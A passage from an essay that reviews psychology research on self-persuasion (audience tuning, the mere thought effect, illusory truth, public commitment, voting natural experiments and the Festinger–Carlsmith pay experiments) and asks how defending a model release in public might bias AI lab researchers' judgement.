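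The same result is also hard to explain with self-perception theory. Students had written their descriptions equally freely whether or not Armin later succeeded, so they should have drawn the same conclusions from what they wrote. One-sided thinking while writing can't be the whole explanation either, although it may still be necessary for the effect.

### Is this self-persuasion or ordinary persuasion?

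Armin supposedly knows Michael personally, so his opinion is evidence of what Michael is like. Someone who has read that Michael rarely changes his mind, and then hears that Armin likes him, has some reason to think he is persistent rather than stubborn. If that fully explained the effect, it would be persuasion by another person rather than self-persuasion.

Knowing the listener's opinion probably doesn't fully explain the bias, because participants who knew it but never wrote a description showed no bias. The paid participants also knew the listener's opinion. And participants had to recall an essay, whose wording doesn't depend on whether Armin likes Michael.

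But it isn't clear how much the speaker's own message contributes. In a pilot study with 37 students, Kopietz and colleagues found that the slant of the message statistically explained at least part of the link between the listener's opinion and what the student remembered. Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022), in *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, had 151 students at Columbia University describe a man called James to two listeners, one who liked him and one who didn't. The students then heard that only one of the listeners had identified James. Their recall leaned towards that listener's opinion, but the study found no sign that the slant of their messages explained this. Being understood by someone may therefore matter more than the name "saying-is-believing" suggests.

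Reading the facts first gives less protection here than it gave the student negotiators. In the pilot study, students learned the listener's opinion only after they had read about Michael, and their recall was still biased (*d* = 1.24). This suggests that Hanna's recall of the test report could be biased too, even though she read it months before she met the podcast host.

Biased memory could lead a speaker to count the same evidence twice. Suppose Hanna is at 50% on whether the release was right, and hears that a well-informed colleague approves of it. If his approval justifies multiplying the odds by 1.5, she should move to 60%. She then describes the test results to him in a way that suits his opinion, and later remembers them as equally strong evidence that the release was right. If she multiplies the odds by 1.5 again for the results, she reaches 69%, although she has learned only her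 colleague's opinion.

### Which listeners have the most influence?

Adapting a message to a higher-ranking listener doesn't seem to influence the speaker more. Echterhoff and others (2009), in a later paper also called *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, had students describe an employee either to a student temp or to a member of the company's board. The students adapted their descriptions to both, but their memories shifted only towards the temp's opinion. The temp knew less about assessing staff, but the students trusted the temp more as someone to share a view with.

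Listeners do seem to affect a speaker's memory more when they have expertise on the particular subject. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication* (2017), Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins studied Germans writing to Turkish listeners, who usually had less effect on the writers' memory than German listeners did. The memory bias appeared when the person described was also Turkish, since the listener might then know better what he was like. It also appeared when three Turkish listeners held the same opinion.

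Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, studied messages about a laptop rather than a stranger, which is somewhat closer to the kind of judgement Hanna makes. After 57 Japanese students read reviews of the laptop and wrote about it to a group of six, their memory of the reviews didn't shift. Their impressions of the laptop moved towards the group's opinion only if the group seemed united and the students trusted its judgement. This suggests that a large and divided public may have little effect, but the evidence is weak because the result depends on a complicated interaction in a small sample.

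Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect*, tested whether it matters if people type or talk. Seventy Chinese students each did both. On average, they remembered people about 1.4 points more favourably after talking face to face than after typing, whatever the listener thought. With either medium, they remembered people about 3.9 points more favourably when the listener's opinion was favourable than when it was unfavourable. The researchers conclude that talking face to face increases the bias when the listener is favourable, and that typing increases it when the listener is unfavourable. A simpler interpretation is that the medium seems to have changed how favourably students remembered people in general, with hardly any change in the listener's influence.

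The size of Yin and Liu's effect is also hard to believe. Their figures imply a *d* of about 5.5 for the effect of the listener's opinion on recall, several times what other researchers have found. The two conditions also differed in more than the medium, because the listener could nod or frown only when meeting the speaker in person.

### How reliable is the effect?

Many experiments, including some in Germany, the United States and China, have found the saying-is-believing effect, but most of those described here were small and several come from the same few researchers. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll expected a *d* of around 1.2, so they planned for about 16 students per group. Published effects from groups that small may be exaggerated, as may those from the early dissonance experiments. Neither Higgins's review nor Yin and Liu's paper mentions a preregistered replication across many laboratories.

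The effect in Pinelli and colleagues' larger experiment is only about *d* = 0.43. It may be small partly because each student wrote two opposing descriptions, whose effects could partly cancel out. When 109 of the students tried to recall the essay again a week later, the bias had disappeared. This conflicts with the effect found after two weeks in 1978, and nobody has established which result is typical.

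### A podcast host, a legislator and colleagues

All these experiments concern what people remember or think about a stranger or a product after reading a short description, so any conclusion about Hanna is an inference. She has months of knowledge about the release, which should make her harder for a listener to influence. But whether the release was right is very uncertain, and uncertainty seems to encourage the effect. When Kopietz and colleagues used false feedback to increase some students' need for certainty, only those students adapted their messages, and they became confident in a view that matched what they had written.

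Talking to a friendly podcast host who likes the release should make the speaker remember it more favourably, provided she respects his judgement and he seems to understand her. The effect should be weaker if she is only being polite or sees the interview as a chore for the press office. The thousands of listeners probably affect her memory less, since she can't tell what they think or whether they understood her.

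A hostile legislator should have less influence. Hanna might concede that the testing was "shorter than ideal" to get through a hearing, without coming to remember it that way. The 2017 experiments suggest that she might move towards the legislator's view if the legislator clearly understood the subject or a whole committee agreed. But she may spend the hearing defending the release instead of adapting her message, which would put her in much the same position as the debaters, whose opponents' arguments didn't undo their self-persuasion.

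The researcher's respected colleagues should influence her most, because she trusts them, they know the subject and they belong to her group. If they favour the release, rehearsing her answers with them could affect her more than the podcast. If they are the lab's sceptics, adapting what she says to them should make her remember the test results as more worrying. Adapting to an audience doesn't always favour the employer, so a researcher who discusses the release mostly with doubters could come to judge it too harshly.

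## What happens when people defend and repeat a view they already hold?

Most people who defend a lab's decision in public probably agreed with it beforehand. Hanna's colleague Mara thought from the start that the release was right, and she is 70% confident of it. When she defends it on a podcast, she doesn't contradict herself, but her view can still change.

It can become more extreme, for example by rising from 70% to 80%.

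People can also become more certain of the view. Attitude certainty is how sure a person is that her view is correct. Before the podcast, Mara might have said 70% but thought any figure between 50% and 85% was reasonable. Afterwards, she might still say 70% but think only figures between 65% and 75% are reasonable.

Or Mara's belief can become harder to change, meaning that the same evidence against it lowers her confidence less. Suppose a report of a serious fault in the model justifies halving the odds that the release was right. Her confidence should then drop from 70% to 54%. If she explains most of the report away and divides the odds by only 1.2, it drops only to 66%.

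These changes don't have to happen together. A colleague who is already at 98% has almost no room to become more extreme, but her view can still become harder to change. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* describes an experiment in which people read a message labelled as strong or weak, and were then told that they had either argued against it or bolstered their own view. People who believed they had argued against a strong message were more certain of their attitudes than those who believed they had argued against a weak one. The label made no clear difference to the attitudes. So a tough interviewer could leave Mara at 70% but more certain of her view, because she thinks she coped well.

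### Thinking about it may be enough

Mara's view might become more extreme before she says anything. In 1973, Sadler and the psychologist Abraham Tesser paired people with a likeable or a dislikeable partner. They then gave some people time to think about the partner and distracted the others. Compared with the distracted people, those who had time to think liked a likeable partner more and a dislikeable partner less.

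Tesser explained this "mere thought" effect by proposing that people make their beliefs about a thing more consistent as they think about it. They come up with new thoughts that fit their first impression and reinterpret those that don't. This is a kind of one-sided search, but the person already has a side and doesn't need to be assigned one.

Having more information might limit the effect. Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and number of cognitions as determinants of attitude change*, asked 64 people about fictitious characters described with either four or eight adjectives. Thinking made attitudes clearly more extreme with four adjectives but not with eight. Perhaps it is easier to imagine the rest of someone's personality when you know very little about them. Mara has read hundreds of pages of test results, so she has less to imagine. But people who have read eight adjectives are not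 experts, and an expert may also be better at explaining away facts that don't fit.

Later researchers looked for other reasons why thinking has this effect. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, considered how people judge their own thoughts. More time to think might make people trust the thoughts they already have, as well as giving them new ones. Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2022), in *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, argue that the attitude a person would like to have influences how her actual attitude changes. Mara would presumably like to feel good about the release, since she helped to build the model.

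If Tesser is right about the mere thought effect, extra thinking alone should have made the essay writers in the tuition experiment dislike the fee increase more. This makes it more likely that arguing for the increase softened their views.

According to *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (2005), earlier research suggested that merely thinking about a subject makes attitudes towards it more extreme, while analysing the reasons for those attitudes makes them less extreme. Someone who lists her reasons may discover that she has fewer than she thought. Preparing for a podcast probably involves some of both, and it isn't obvious which would influence Mara more.

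### Arguments that come easily

Across four studies, Briñol and colleagues found that people arguing for a view they already held persuaded themselves more when they aimed their arguments at someone else, and attributed this to effort. Other research suggests that people's own arguments persuade them more when the arguments are easy to come up with. *Helping made easy* reports that people were more inclined to help others when they found it easy to think of arguments for doing so. *Train to sustain*, a trial of a training course, cites research in which one or two self-generated arguments could be more persuasive than ten from someone else, even when those ten were better. This advantage shrank when people had to come up with many arguments of their own.

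These findings are compatible if the effect of effort depends on whether it turns up good arguments. Someone who works hard and finds good arguments will probably be impressed by the case, but someone who finds few despite the effort may conclude that few exist.

Arguing for one's own view can weaken it. *Meta-Cognition Predicts Attitude Depolarization and Intentions to Engage With the Opposition* reports two studies, with 276 and 495 participants, in which people argued for their own opinions. In the first, people who had little confidence in their attempt were more likely to end up with a less extreme opinion. In the second, the link between confidence and extremity was the same whatever the audience thought. Low confidence may not have caused the change, because people who already had doubts might both argue less confidently and moderate their views.

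It can be reasonable to become less sure of a view after struggling to defend it. Hanna would have had good reason to be less confident if her weekend of searching had turned up nothing, and the same goes for Mara if she stumbles through an interview because she can't think of a good answer.

But arguments also come more easily with practice. Suppose that on Mara's first attempt, good arguments would come easily 80% of the time if the release was right and 50% of the time if it was wrong. If they come easily, her confidence that the release was right should rise from 70% to 79%. By her tenth podcast, they will come easily whether or not it was right, because she has given the same answers nine times. Their ease is then no longer evidence. If she still treats it as evidence, she will become more confident each time because she has become more fluent.

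### Advocating harder after a setback

People sometimes advocate a belief more when they begin to doubt it. In a case study by Festinger, believers tried harder to win converts after evidence had contradicted their religious beliefs. Gal and Rucker (2010) started from that case in *When in Doubt, Shout!* and ran three experiments in which they undermined some people's confidence in closely held beliefs. Those people put more effort into advocating the beliefs, or said they intended to advocate them more, than people whose confidence was intact. The effect was weaker among people who had been able to affirm their beliefs.

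This seems to conflict with the finding that people who are more certain of an attitude are generally more willing to persuade others, but both could be true. Most keen advocates may be confident, while someone who suddenly becomes keener after bad news may be trying to recover her confidence. An outsider can't tell which is true of Mara from how energetically she defends the release.

It isn't clear how well the result replicates, and three experiments from one paper are not enough to settle it. If it does hold up, a report of a serious fault could shake Mara's confidence in the release and lead her to argue harder for it. Arguing could then restore her confidence, even though she has learned nothing in the release's favour. This sequence is speculative because it combines findings from separate experiments.

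### Reading the same claim again

Someone who defends a decision for a year will repeat her arguments and hear colleagues repeat them too. Psychologists have mostly studied repetition with statements that other people wrote. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment that Hasher and colleagues published in 1977. They asked people to rate the validity of statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", then asked again two and four weeks later with a mix of repeated and new statements. People rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

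The usual explanation is that people think a claim is more likely to be true when it is easy to take in. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that ease can be a reasonable clue, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But repetition also makes a claim easier to take in, and people notice the ease more than its source. Mara would make the same mistake if she took the ease of her well-practised answers as a sign that the release was right.

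The effect seems to be widespread. According to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, researchers have found it in people aged 5 to 80, and with trivia, headlines, rumours, marketing claims and opinions.

Repetition may also have only a small effect on how true a statement seems, judging by one recent registered replication. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, 296 people rated repeated trivia statements 0.15 points truer than new ones, and repeated conspiracy statements 0.08 points truer. The researchers report standardised effects of 0.26 and 0.18, calculated from the spread of individual people's differences between repeated and new statements. Dividing by the spread of the ratings themselves, as one would when comparing two separate groups, gives about 0.16 and 0.08.

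More repetition increases the effect, but probably with diminishing returns. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. The more often people had seen a statement, the truer they thought it was, but the second encounter made the most difference and later ones added less and less. If spoken claims work the same way, five podcasts should affect Mara more than one does, but much less than five times as much.

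Knowing the subject doesn't seem to prevent the effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* cites work by Fazio and colleagues in which repetition made statements seem truer even when people knew they were false. In the study of climate claims, repetition made sceptical claims more believable to people who endorse climate science. Most such people aren't climate scientists, though, so this doesn't show how repetition affects specialists.

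Hearing colleagues repeat that "the testing was thorough" could make the claim seem truer to Mara even if she never gave an interview. A study of lab researchers would have to separate this effect of repetition from self-persuasion, because those who speak for the lab most often probably also hear its arguments most often.

### Saying it again

*Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity* (Downing, Judd and Brauer, 1992) comes closer to Mara's situation. Sixty-one students at the University of Colorado saw political issues such as gun control and nuclear power on a screen and said aloud how they felt about each one. They had nine seconds per issue and knew that a neutral answer was fine. Each issue came up one, three or five times, in random order. The students then rated how much they supported or opposed each policy on a 29-point scale.

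Students generally gave more extreme ratings on issues they had spoken about more often. Their ratings averaged 7.98 points from neutral, out of a possible 14, on issues they hadn't spoken about. The average was 7.78 points for issues they had spoken about once, 8.20 for three times and 9.08 for five times. Talking about an issue for less than 50 seconds moved them about one point further from neutral.

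Different students spoke about different issues, so the result doesn't just reflect strong feelings about particular topics. No one tried to persuade the students or asked them to defend a side.

Unlike in Hassan and Barber's results, stating a view once seems to have had no effect, and most of the increase came between the third and fifth times. But a straight line fits the figures well enough, and the experiment is too small to show the exact pattern. It is still unclear whether Mara's tenth defence of the release would affect her view more or less than her second.

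Downing and colleagues also had judges rate what the students said. As students repeated an answer, they gave fewer reasons and became slightly more extreme. Neither trend quite reached statistical significance, and the judges could sometimes tell that a student was repeating an answer. Still, the trends suggest a plausible way for a view to shift. On her first podcast, Mara may say that the release was right, but that she wanted three more weeks of testing and worried about one of the results. By the fifth, she may just say that it was right. If she later judges the release by recalling what she usually says about it, she won't recall her doubts.

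A simpler explanation for the shorter answers is that people leave out what they have already said. That would not explain the more extreme ratings on the questionnaire afterwards.

### Does giving a number prevent the drift?

In an earlier experiment, Powell and Fazio found that people who repeatedly stated an attitude could report it faster but didn't become more extreme. Their participants answered on a numerical scale every time, and Downing and colleagues suspected that people remembered their earlier numbers and repeated them. To test this, they had half of 150 students give their repeated answers on a nine-point scale and the other half choose between two words, such as "good" and "bad". Only the students who chose between two words gave more extreme final ratings the more often they had answered, though the difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant.

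Being forced to choose might have pushed neutral students to one side and kept them there. The spoken experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because those students were free to be neutral.

Mara is more like the students who used a scale if she says "about 70%" in every interview, and more like those whose views drifted if she says "I think it was the right call". But the scale may have hidden a change in the students' views rather than prevented it, since someone who remembers giving a 6 may give another 6 to be consistent.

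In both groups, students who had stated an attitude more often generally reported it faster. Earlier research by Fazio and colleagues found that attitudes guide behaviour more when they come to mind easily. So repetition could matter even if Mara stays at 70%, because her approval of the last release may be the first thing she thinks of when the lab discusses the next one.

Downing and colleagues thought that repetition might work by linking a thing more firmly with the words people use for it. To test this, they had 55 students repeatedly describe the colours of Chinese characters, which ranged from red through purple to blue. When the students later saw the characters in black, they recalled colours closer to pure red or pure blue for the ones they had described most often. That fits the explanation, but the students may also just have remembered those colours better and guessed something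 in the middle for colours they had forgotten. The researchers warn against pressing the comparison with attitudes too far.

### A specialist repeating a judgement about risk

Suppose Mara keeps telling interviewers that the new model is unlikely to help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. Repetition should affect her less than it affects a student reacting to "nuclear power" within nine seconds, because she has a considered view and detailed evidence. But experts may disagree about how to interpret that evidence, and the absence of an attack wouldn't show whether the model was safe or nobody had tried hard enough. This makes her claim hard to check, like the statements researchers choose for illusory truth experiments because people are unlikely to know whether they are true.

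Downing and colleagues measured attitudes within the same session and suspected that the effect would fade. Mara's interviews may be weeks apart, so the effect of each could wear off before the next. But she may rehearse the claim, for example in meetings, talks and emails, much more often than she makes it in public.

Interviewers will also raise objections, which nobody did in the Colorado experiments. These objections might remind her of the doubts she has stopped mentioning. But she will soon have practised answers to the common ones, and answering them well could make her more certain.

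A lab could better measure how much repetition raises its researchers' confidence by copying the Colorado design. It could choose several claims that its researchers already accept, randomly pick which ones each researcher explains in five internal talks, and ask them a month later how likely each claim is to be true. If people had become more confident only in the claims they had explained, and had seen no more evidence for those than for the others, repetition would be the most likely cause. Comparing researchers who speak often with those who rarely do wouldn't show the size of the effect, because the most confident people may volunteer most.

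## Does a public commitment change later attitudes?

When Mara defends the release on a podcast, she also commits to that position publicly, and anyone can play the recording back to her if she later changes her mind. That could affect her in two easily confused ways.

A public commitment could make her reluctant to change what she says. After a report of a serious fault, she may go on saying 70% because she doesn't want to look unreliable or embarrass the lab, whatever she privately thinks. Or the commitment could make her private view harder to change. Listeners might hear the same answer in both cases, but only the second would be self-persuasion.

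### Writing down an answer before hearing the others

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard tested how well people stick to a judgement when everyone else disagrees. They asked 101 students at New York University to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Each student also learned what seemed to be three other people's answers, which actually came from accomplices or from lights that the experimenter controlled. Each student did 18 trials while looking at the lines and 18 from memory. In each set, the others all gave the same, plainly wrong answer 12 times, so a student could follow them into error up to 24 times.

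Before learning what the others thought, some students wrote their own answer on an erasable pad that they wiped after each trial, an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, or a signed sheet that they handed to the experimenter. The table shows how often, on average, students then gave the same wrong answer as the others.

| What the student wrote first | Answering anonymously | Answering face to face |
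| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Answer on an erasable pad | 3.90 | Not tested |
| Answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Answer on a signed sheet | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Students went along with the others' answers less if they had written down their own, even on a pad that nobody else would see. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that the pad worked partly by keeping students from misremembering their first answer. They attribute the further drop, from 3.90 errors to 1.38, to students feeling that the experimenter expected them to stand by what they had signed.

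But the unsigned sheets worked as well as the signed ones, and slightly better when students answered face to face. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students didn't really believe the unsigned sheets were private. Or permanence may matter more than publicity. A sheet kept all of a student's earlier answers in front of her, while the pad was blank again after each trial. The signed and unsigned sheets differed only in whether the experimenter would see who had written what, and comparing them gives no sign that publicity helped.

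The experiment also measured only students' answers. A student who stuck to her written answer may have privately begun to doubt her eyesight, and one who went along with the others may have known they were wrong.

In this case, commitment made people more accurate because their first answer was usually right. It would presumably also have made them stick to a wrong first answer. Hanna might have found it easier to resist her colleagues if she had said on a podcast, before the release, that she thought it had a 40% chance of being right. Public commitment favours the employer only if people mostly speak publicly in its favour.

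Colleagues may also be harder to resist than strangers. Deutsch and Gerard told some students that they were in a group competing for theatre tickets and that each member's mistakes would count against the group. These students wrote nothing down, answered anonymously, and followed the others 12.47 times on average, more than twice as often as students who weren't in a group. Nearly half of them mentioned feeling obliged to the other members, even though following them hurt the group's chances of winning.

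### Does an audience change the private view?

Gonzales and Hancock (2008) cite several studies, including Tice (1992), which suggest that the way people present themselves affects how they see themselves more when they are aware of an audience. Someone who acts confidently in front of others might therefore come to think of herself as more confident than if she had acted that way alone.

This is relevant to Mara if she presents herself on podcasts as a careful person at a careful lab, but it is less clear that it would affect her view of a particular release. People judge their own character partly by how they behave, and other people's reactions are some evidence of it, but a podcast audience can't tell Mara whether three weeks of testing was enough.

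In the replication across 39 laboratories, students who agreed aloud to write the essay and signed a form changed their attitudes no more than those who didn't, which is a reason to doubt that formal commitment adds much. However, the form recorded only their agreement to write the essay, not an endorsement of the opinion in it.

### Just old enough to vote

Researchers can use elections to study commitment over years rather than minutes. Voters choose a side, and they may later have reason to regret it. But comparing voters with nonvoters doesn't show how voting affects their attitudes, because people who care more about a candidate are more likely to vote.

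Jack Brehm's 1956 laboratory experiment has a similar problem. He asked people to rate household appliances and then choose between two they had rated equally. When they rated the appliances again twenty minutes later, they preferred the one they had chosen. According to Elinder (2009), in *Correcting Mistakes*, the economist Keith Chen pointed out in 2008 that ratings are imprecise, and that a choice reveals something about what people already preferred. Someone who rates both a toaster and a kettle 6 out of 10 and then chooses the toaster may have liked it slightly more all along.

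Washington and Mullainathan (2009), in *Sticking with Your Vote*, avoided this problem by using the voting age. Americans who turn 18 just before a presidential election can vote in it, while those who turn 18 just after can't. Birth dates don't depend on people's views of the candidates, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike. This makes it a natural experiment, in which the age rule assigns eligibility to vote roughly at random.

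One study found that, two years after a presidential election, young people who had been old enough to vote in it were two to three times as polarised in their opinions of the president as those who had been too young. Elinder reports that the gap between the ratings given by supporters of the president's party and by everyone else was 9.3 points wider, on a scale from 0 to 100, among those who had been eligible.

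Only about 48% of the eligible young people had voted. If voting caused the whole difference, it must have widened the gap among those who voted by roughly 19 points (9.3 divided by 0.48), which is a lot for a single ballot. Being eligible may have affected people in other ways, for example if campaigns sent them more leaflets or they paid more attention to the news.

### The effect was gone by the next election

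Elinder asked whether the difference lasts until people vote again. He compared people who had been old enough to vote in the previous election with people about to vote for the first time, using surveys from the weeks before Swedish elections between 1979 and 2002. Any effect should be easier to find in Sweden, because between 79% and 89% of first-time voters there had turned out.

The Swedish study found no clear effect. On a scale from 0 to 10, past eligibility to vote changed the gap in ratings of the prime minister's party by −0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to 0.55. The American result would be 0.93 on the same scale, which is above that range, so there probably wasn't an effect of that size just before Swedish elections. The Swedish surveys can't show whether there was one two years earlier.

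The American evidence is less precise. Elinder estimated that, just before the next presidential election, eligibility had widened the gap by 1.8 points out of 100, with an interval from about −5 to 9. He also tried twelve other questions about the president, such as whether he was moral or made people angry. Only one gave even weak support for an effect of voting, which could easily be luck with that many questions. Washington and Mullainathan had also found almost no effect just before the next election, although they thought their estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

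Elinder gives two possible reasons why the effect had disappeared. Voters may admit their mistakes to themselves once they have a chance to correct them, or the bias may wear off gradually. He can't distinguish between these explanations with his data.

Alternatively, the voters' bias may have persisted while the comparison group caught up. By the time of the surveys, people who had been too young to vote in the previous election had been through a campaign and were about to vote. Picking a side may have made them as partisan as the earlier voters, even before they cast a ballot.

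If people correct themselves when they have to choose again, Hanna might judge the lab's next release fairly even though she still defends the last one. If the bias only wears off with time, she may still have it at her next interview.

### Attachment to a party may last longer

In *Does Choice Bring Loyalty?*, Dinas (2014) studied people's attachment to a party rather than their opinion of a politician. He argues that voters rationalise their choice and also take it as a sign of which group they belong to.

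Dinas's data come from Americans who were in their last year of high school in 1965 and answered further surveys in 1973, 1982 and 1997. The voting age in 1968 was 21, so those born before early November 1947 could vote in that year's presidential election and their slightly younger classmates couldn't. Dinas (2013) reports in a summary of the work that 16.8% of those who had been eligible felt strongly attached to a party in 1973, compared with 9.5% of those who hadn't. The difference remained in 1982 but had disappeared by 1997, when the respondents were about 50.

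Dinas checked whether being eligible to vote had led people to learn more about politics. Eligible people were no more knowledgeable or interested than ineligible people, which makes that explanation less likely. Voting for the party they already preferred seemed to strengthen people's attachment to it, and voting for another party seemed to weaken it.

Everyone in the study was old enough to vote in 1972, so the difference in 1973 had lasted through another presidential election. This is hard to reconcile with Elinder's results unless attachment to a party lasts longer than an opinion of whoever is in power. That is plausible, since a president's rating depends on what he has done lately. But Dinas's comparison relies on one school year and one unusually turbulent election, and the effect could be smaller at other times.

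### A letter about party registration

Gerber, Huber and Washington (2009), in *Party Affiliation, Partisanship, and Political Beliefs*, ran an experiment that came closer to public commitment. In Connecticut, people must register with a party to vote in its presidential primary, and the state keeps a record of who has registered. In January 2008, the researchers surveyed 1,540 registered voters who called themselves independent but said they felt closer to one of the two main parties. They then sent a random half of them a registration form and a letter that explained the rule without favouring either party.

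About a third of the 1,540 answered a second survey in June. Among them, the letter had raised registration with the party they leaned towards by 7.2 percentage points. It had also made people 5 to 8 points more likely, depending on the statistical adjustments, to call themselves a Democrat or a Republican. Their voting intentions and opinions of the parties had moved in the same direction by about a sixth of a standard deviation.

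The researchers found no sign that the letter had brought people's policy opinions closer to their party's side on Iraq, taxing the rich, the economy or unemployment. Most people had probably already made up their minds on these familiar issues, and June may have been too early to see a change.

Extra campaign material doesn't seem to explain the results. People who received the letter didn't report more contact with campaigns, and the parties would hardly have had time to find out who had registered.

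It is less certain that registering caused the change. The letter increased both registration and party identification by about 7 percentage points. If registering were the whole cause, nearly everyone the letter persuaded to register must have begun identifying with a party as a result. Gerber and colleagues also estimate that coming to identify with a party shifted people's voting intentions and opinions of the parties by more than two standard deviations, which seems implausibly large. Either chance exaggerated the results, or the letter also influenced people who never sent in the form.

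The results for people who felt close to neither party point towards the second explanation. Those who got the letter were about 9 to 12 percentage points more likely to still call themselves independent in June, although they had nothing to sign. Considering whether to join a party and deciding against it may have been enough to strengthen their view of themselves as independents. The evidence is weak, since the comparison included only about 210 people, but it suggests that a commitment can have an effect without being public.

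### From joining a party to joining a lab

J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, summarises the Connecticut experiment in *Understanding the Connection Between Party Affiliation, Partisanship, and Political Beliefs*. The summary notes that many organisations ask people to declare or affirm that they belong to a group, and suggests that doing so might itself affect their attitudes. Signing an employment contract could have the same effect, although the experiment didn't test this. If it does, Mara's attitudes may have started to shift when she accepted the job, long before she went on a podcast.

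The Connecticut results also suggest that Mara might come to think better of her lab and worse of its competitors without changing her mind about how long safety tests should last. The debaters showed almost the opposite pattern, changing their beliefs about the facts but hardly changing their giving. Perhaps joining a side mainly affects loyalty, while arguing for it mainly affects beliefs about the matter in dispute. This is only a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways.

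Voters cast a secret ballot and don't have to explain their choice. The voting studies are therefore evidence about acting for a side, such as by helping to build a model, more than about defending it in public. When Hanna defends the release on a podcast, she also has to come up with arguments, which probably affects her attitudes more than being on record does. But if she would find it embarrassing to retract her defence, being on record could keep her looking for reasons to support the release, even if publicity has no direct effect on what she thinks.

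Canvassers, protesters and legislators would make a better comparison than voters, because they act under their own names and often have to give reasons. Like voters, they choose their causes, but a campaign with too many volunteers could address this by choosing its canvassers by lottery and later surveying all the volunteers, including those it turned away, about their views. The survey should be anonymous because canvassers may not want to tell neighbours whose doors they knocked on that they have changed their minds.

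## Does high pay protect a researcher's judgement or bend it?

Researchers at AI labs, unlike voters, are paid by the side they may end up defending, and many are paid a great deal. Under cognitive dissonance theory, high pay could protect their judgement, because someone who thinks she spoke for the money has no need to believe what she said. But if people tend to believe whatever benefits them financially, more money should make their judgement worse.

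### One dollar or twenty

The case that high pay protects judgement goes back to a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith. They had male students at Stanford spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said that someone usually told the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were, but that this person couldn't come. He offered each student either $1 or $20 (over $200 today) to fill in and be on call in future. The next participant, a woman working for the researchers, objected that a friend had found the experiment boring. Most of the students assured her that it was interesting.

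An interviewer who didn't know what anyone had been paid then asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to 5. A control group, who hadn't lied to anyone, averaged −0.45. Students paid one dollar averaged 1.35. Those paid twenty averaged −0.05, and their difference from the control group could easily be chance. Festinger and Carlsmith attributed the results to insufficient justification, meaning that one dollar was too little to explain the lie, so the students made it less of a lie by deciding that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable.

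The students paid one dollar don't seem to have tried harder to be convincing. Raters who read transcripts of the conversations scored these students slightly lower than the others for persuasiveness and for how much they praised the tasks. This makes it less likely that the students paid one dollar had simply come up with more arguments.

However, Festinger and Carlsmith left out seven of the 27 students offered one dollar and four of the 24 offered twenty, leaving only 20 in each group. The seven included two who told the woman that the tasks were boring and one who demanded her phone number so that he could explain later. These students were probably among the least likely to have persuaded themselves, so leaving them out may have exaggerated the effect of the small payment.

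### More pay, more change

Other researchers soon found instead that larger payments produced more attitude change. In *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967) suspected that people in those experiments hadn't felt free to refuse. They paid 40 students either 50 cents or $2.50 to write in favour of a speaker ban, and let only half of them decide whether to write. Kuru's (2011) seminar presentation on the paper gives the average attitudes afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher scores mean more support for the ban.

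| Situation | Paid 50 cents | Paid $2.50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free to refuse | 2.96 | 1.64 |
| Not free to refuse | 1.66 | 2.34 |

Students who wrote nothing averaged 1.71. So the small payment changed attitudes when students could refuse, and the large payment changed them when students couldn't. The second result may be because people come to like things they associate with a reward.

In another experiment, the researchers found that less pay produced more change when people knew the amount before they decided, but more pay produced more change when they learned it after committing themselves. Hanna knew her salary when she accepted her job, but she may not have known what her shares would be worth. If these results apply to her at all, her salary might protect her judgement while her shares bend it.

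Calder's *Attitude change and attitude attribution* found a similar pattern among 108 women who told someone that a dull task was interesting. Pay made a difference only if the lie had bad consequences, and the direction of its effect again depended on whether the women had a choice.

*Studies in Forced Compliance* (Helmreich and Collins, 1968) describes the experiment most like a podcast. The researchers paid 66 male students 50 cents or $2.50 to record arguments for compulsory government limits on family size, which the students strongly opposed. Some gave their names on video and agreed not to reveal their real opinion for the rest of the semester. Others were also filmed but could explain themselves in a second recording, and the rest made an anonymous audio tape. Students on video changed their attitudes more when they were paid 50 cents, even if they could explain themselves later.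 Students on anonymous audio changed more when they were paid $2.50, but that difference could have been due to chance.

On video, students who got 50 cents and had no chance to explain themselves averaged about 19 on a scale from 0 to 30, up from 2 or below. But there were only 11 of them, and three others had refused the same offer, more refusals than in any other group. Helmreich and Collins also mention five earlier attempts with signed or otherwise public essays, none of which found that lower pay produced more change.

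These experiments make it plausible that a large fee sometimes protects people from believing what they say. They don't make it very likely, because they were small and the tuition experiment casts doubt on whether free choice matters.

### Does a salary explain a podcast?

The argument that high pay protects AI researchers' judgement has two premises. The first is that pay is enough to explain why they defend the lab. The second is that people keep their original view when they have enough explanation for what they said. If both are true, well-paid researchers keep their original views.

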